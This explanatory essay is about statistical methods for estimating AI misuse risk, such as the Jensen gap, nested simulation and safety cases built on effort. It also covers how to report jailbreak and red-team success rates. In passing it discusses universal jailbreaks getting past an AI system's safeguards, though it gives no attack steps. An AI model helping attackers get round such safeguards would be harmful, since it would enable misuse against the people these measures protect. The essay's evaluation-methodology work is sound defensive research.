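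Means are better inputs than best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If these are 10, 100 and 10,000, the mean is 1,735, so using the best guess of 100 would understate expected harm by a factor of 17. Murray and colleagues warn against combining best guesses directly for this reason. In the one scenario that human experts assessed, small-business ransomware, the mean loss with AI help was above the 75th percentile, so using the median would also have understated it considerably.

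The 17.7% in the ten-step example is correct for calculating expected harm, but it overstates the chance of at least one success. If attackers make 100 attempts in a year, the first expert's figures imply a 45.5% chance of at least one success and the second's imply practically 100%, for an average of 72.7%. Using 17.7% instead gives practically 100%.

Even the 45.5% depends on what the expert was estimating. In eight of the nine scenarios, language models stood in for human experts. These models were told that the chance of success varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and asked for the mean over all attempts. Using that mean to estimate whether repeated attempts eventually succeed works only if every attempt involves a new attacker and a new target.

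Multiplying the average success rates of each step can also underestimate how often attacks succeed when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% of attackers get through both steps, because those who pass the first are mostly the skilled ones. SaferAI asks experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. In this example, that raises the second estimate to 82%, and 50% times 82% gives the correct 41%.

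The simulation has only one loop. Murray and colleagues explain that its randomness represents uncertainty about the inputs, "not run-to-run outcome variability". They list a two-level simulation as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the first version simple. The simulation therefore produces a distribution of expected harm, which can look very different from the distribution of actual harm. If every expert agreed on a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack, the published distribution would be a single spike at $10 million, even though the actual loss each year would be either zero or $1 billion.

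The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### A safety case based on effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch an argument that a developer could use to show that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a threshold. Their model covers novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

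a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of such attempts, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after an effort of length t, and f(t) is the distribution of effort.

Here p is a curve, and the integral averages it over attackers who spend different amounts of time. Plugging in the average time instead would give a different answer. Suppose nine in ten novices spend one month and one in ten spends ten months, so the average is 1.9 months. If the chance of success grows with the square of the time spent, the average chance is about three times the chance at 1.9 months.

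The model represents safeguards as a delay, the extra time a novice needs to get the same answers from the AI system while working around them. The average delay can mislead too. Suppose a novice needs ten weeks' worth of answers and gives up after 20 weeks. If every novice lost 30 weeks, nobody would finish. But if half of them know a working jailbreak and lose no time, while the others lose 60 weeks, the average delay is still 30 weeks and half of them finish. Clymer and colleagues treat the delay as a random variable and record a separate curve for each tester who tries to get past the safeguards, which keeps the information needed to calculate how many novices finish.

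The models also assume that attempts are independent, but a universal jailbreak, which works on any request, would help every novice at once. The independence assumption affects the estimated chance of at least one success. It doesn't affect expected damage, because the expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances even if the attempts tend to succeed together.

The model simulates that case by releasing a universal jailbreak on a chosen day. In the example, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, longer than the one month allowed for the developer to respond. Nobody knows the real release date in advance, so an analyst estimating the chance of at least one disaster would have to draw a date at random for each simulated year.

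### Newer models

Risk models published in 2026 keep the same structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows SaferAI in multiplying the annual number of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success. For biological attacks, it develops only the success probability and gives no illustrative values for the other two factors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* estimates expected harm from catastrophic terrorism using the rate of attempts, their success rate and the severity of the harm.

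Some researchers doubt that multiplying such factors helps. One commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, discussing SaferAI's work, argued that the product is much less informative than asking experts directly about the outcome. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses both methods. It combines a model of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage with a small survey GovAI ran in 2025.

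GovAI concludes that worms could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits. It also asked respondents for the probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026. Annual damage and this probability need separate estimates because an expected loss of $3 billion a year could come from a 30% chance of one $10 billion attack or from 30 near-certain attacks that cost $100 million each.

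Asking respondents directly for the chance of at least one attack avoids the repeated-attempt formula but makes it harder to see why they disagree. A simulation that keeps the factors separate can both estimate that chance and show why respondents disagree.

### Nested simulation

The extension that SaferAI left out is called nested simulation, or two-dimensional Monte Carlo. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes its use in risk analysis, with bacteria in farm-pasteurised milk as an example of a problem that involves both chance variation and ignorance. For repeated attacks, the procedure is:

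1. Draw a success rate p from the distribution that describes what the analyst doesn't know.
2. Keep that p and simulate k attempts. Record the number of successes and whether there was at least one.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with the same p. Record the average number of successes and the share of campaigns with at least one.
4. Go back to step 1 and draw a new p. After many draws, average both results, but also keep the results for each draw.

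Step 1 starts each pass of the outer loop, which represents uncertainty about the success rate. Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, which simulates chance. The table uses the five equally likely rates from the first example, with 10,000 attempts. Because there are only five rates, we can use each one once and replace the inner loop with the formula.

| Rate drawn | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
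| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| Average of the five | 222 | 74.5% |
| Mean rate (2.2%) plugged in | 222 | practically 100% |

The plug-in estimate gets the expected number of successes right and overstates the chance of at least one by 25 percentage points.

If the loops are in the wrong order, so that the program draws a new p for every attempt, it returns practically 100%, the same as the plug-in estimate. Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, because the expected number of successes would still be 222.

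The inner loop is needed when no formula fits, for example because the defender blocks the attacker after ten failures or the attacker learns from failures. The analyst must then decide how many rates to draw in the outer loop and how many campaigns to simulate for each rate in the inner loop. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) notes that too few outer draws make the results noisy and too few inner runs bias them.

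In the example, an average chance estimated from 100 randomly drawn rates would typically be off by about 3.6 percentage points, however many campaigns the program simulated for each rate. If it simulated only one campaign per rate, the average over many draws would still be the correct 74.5%, but the estimated chance for each draw would be either 0% or 100%. Success would then seem near-certain for about 74.5% of draws, although it is near-certain for only three of the five rates, or 60%.

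Keeping the results for each draw lets the analyst report more than an average. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of risk analysis proposed by the risk analyst Paté-Cornell. The lowest identifies the worst case, and the highest produces a family of risk curves that show both the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those estimates. A nested simulation provides the results needed to plot these curves, whether or not one thinks uncertainty from lack of knowledge should be averaged.

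### When the expected number is enough

For a known p, the expected number of successes in k attempts is kp. This is linear in p, so averaging it over the possible values of p gives k times the mean of p. The expected number of successes therefore has no Jensen gap, unlike the chance of at least one success.

How harm accumulates determines which result an analyst needs. If every success does the same damage, as when a fraudster empties one bank account after another, expected harm is the damage per success times the expected number of successes. SaferAI's models mostly describe this kind of harm, spread over many victims. If the first success does all the damage, as when an attacker copies a secret file, expected harm is that damage times the chance of at least one success. In the five-rate example, multiplying by the expected number of successes instead would count the same loss 222 times,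 giving almost 300 times the correct figure.

Many attacks fall in between. Suppose the first success costs a company $1 million and each later one costs $1,000. With the five rates and 10,000 attempts, the expected cost is about $967,000, of which $745,000 comes from the first success. Using the mean rate instead gives $1.22 million, which is 26% too high.

The expected number can be a poor guide to what will happen, even where it is the right measure. In the example, it is 222, but with four of the five rates it would be 100 or less.

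### Is overstating the risk harmless?

An analyst who accepts all this might still use the plug-in estimate because it overestimates the risk. A safety case only has to show that risk is below a threshold, so an upper bound is enough. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case this way, using assumptions that they admit are sometimes false but that a developer can make conservative.

A cautious bound is enough when it shows that the risk is acceptable. If the average success rate μ is one in a million and the attacker has k = 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most the earlier limit of kμ, which is 0.1%. A company that can accept a 0.1% risk needs no further analysis.

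When the bound is near 100%, using it to compare systems can rank them wrongly. Suppose an attack on system A succeeds 1% of the time against every target. On system B, it always succeeds against 2% of targets and never against the rest. B has the higher average rate, 2%, so the plug-in estimate ranks it as worse for any number of attempts. But after 1,000 attempts on each target, the attacker has broken practically all of A's targets and only 2% of B's. A is already worse by the third attempt, so a cautious buyer who relied on the estimate would have chosen the more dangerous system.

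An estimate near 100% also doesn't show how much a safeguard helps. Suppose the developer of system A can choose between two filters. One cuts the success rate on every target from 1% to 0.1%, while the other makes 90% of targets immune and leaves the rest at 1%. At 10,000 attempts per target, the first filter leaves practically every target breakable and the second protects 90% of them. But both reduce the average rate to 0.1%, so the plug-in estimate is 99.995% for both, and the developer could wrongly conclude that neither is worth buying.

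Murray and colleagues criticise safety rules based only on an AI model's capabilities because such rules can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk. A risk estimate that stays near 100% can't show this either. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. People may also stop acting on a warning that never changes.

The plug-in estimate can be too low when persistent attackers are more skilled, when success rates change during an attack, or when an analyst squares the average pass rate of two similar safeguards. An analyst who wants a margin of safety can calculate the average correctly and then add a stated margin that others can check.

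### What evaluators should publish

Most of these errors are avoidable if evaluators publish a few more numbers. The most useful are the counts of successes and attempts for each target, which the pooled rate leaves out. Evaluators could provide these in one line stating how many targets had no successes, how many had one, and so on, without revealing anything about how the attacks work.

If the attempts on each target are independent, readers can use the number of successes per target to estimate the chance of eventual success within any budget up to the number of attempts made. If the attacker learns between attempts, readers also need to know which attempt first succeeded on each target. An attacker who succeeds only on attempts 91 to 100 has the same count as one who succeeds only on the first ten, but has no success within a budget of 50 attempts. Publishing the share of targets broken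 within several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, covers both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three language models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts changed which of two attacks looked stronger. They recommend giving each attack the same number of responses and reporting cumulative failure over repeated attempts.

Evaluators should also report whether the attacker repeated one request or switched to new ones, saw the results of earlier attempts, and stopped after a success. The share of hostile messages matters when applying the results to a system in use. Feng and colleagues extend their model to a stream of messages, each with some probability of being an attack. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, a million messages contain about 1,000 attempts, and it still matters whether those attempts concern one request or many.

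Whether an average success rate overstates or understates the risk depends on how success is defined. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which requires at least one success in k attempts, with a stricter rule that requires all k to succeed. Suppose the success rate per attempt is equally likely to be 10% or 90% on a given target. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 70.5%, and the chance of five successes is 29.5%. Using the mean of 50% instead gives 96.9%, which is too high, and 3.1%, which is too low.

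The choice of grader can matter even more than the rule. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attacks written in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when graded by a keyword check and 2.7% when graded by a language model with stricter criteria. Evaluators should therefore publish how often their grader disagrees with human judgements.

Risk modelers could publish their simulation draws, listing the number of attempts and the success rate together for each draw. Others could then apply the repeated-attempt formula to each draw and average the results. They would also need to know which attempts share a target or an attacker, since they can't work that out from a mean success rate over many kinds of target.
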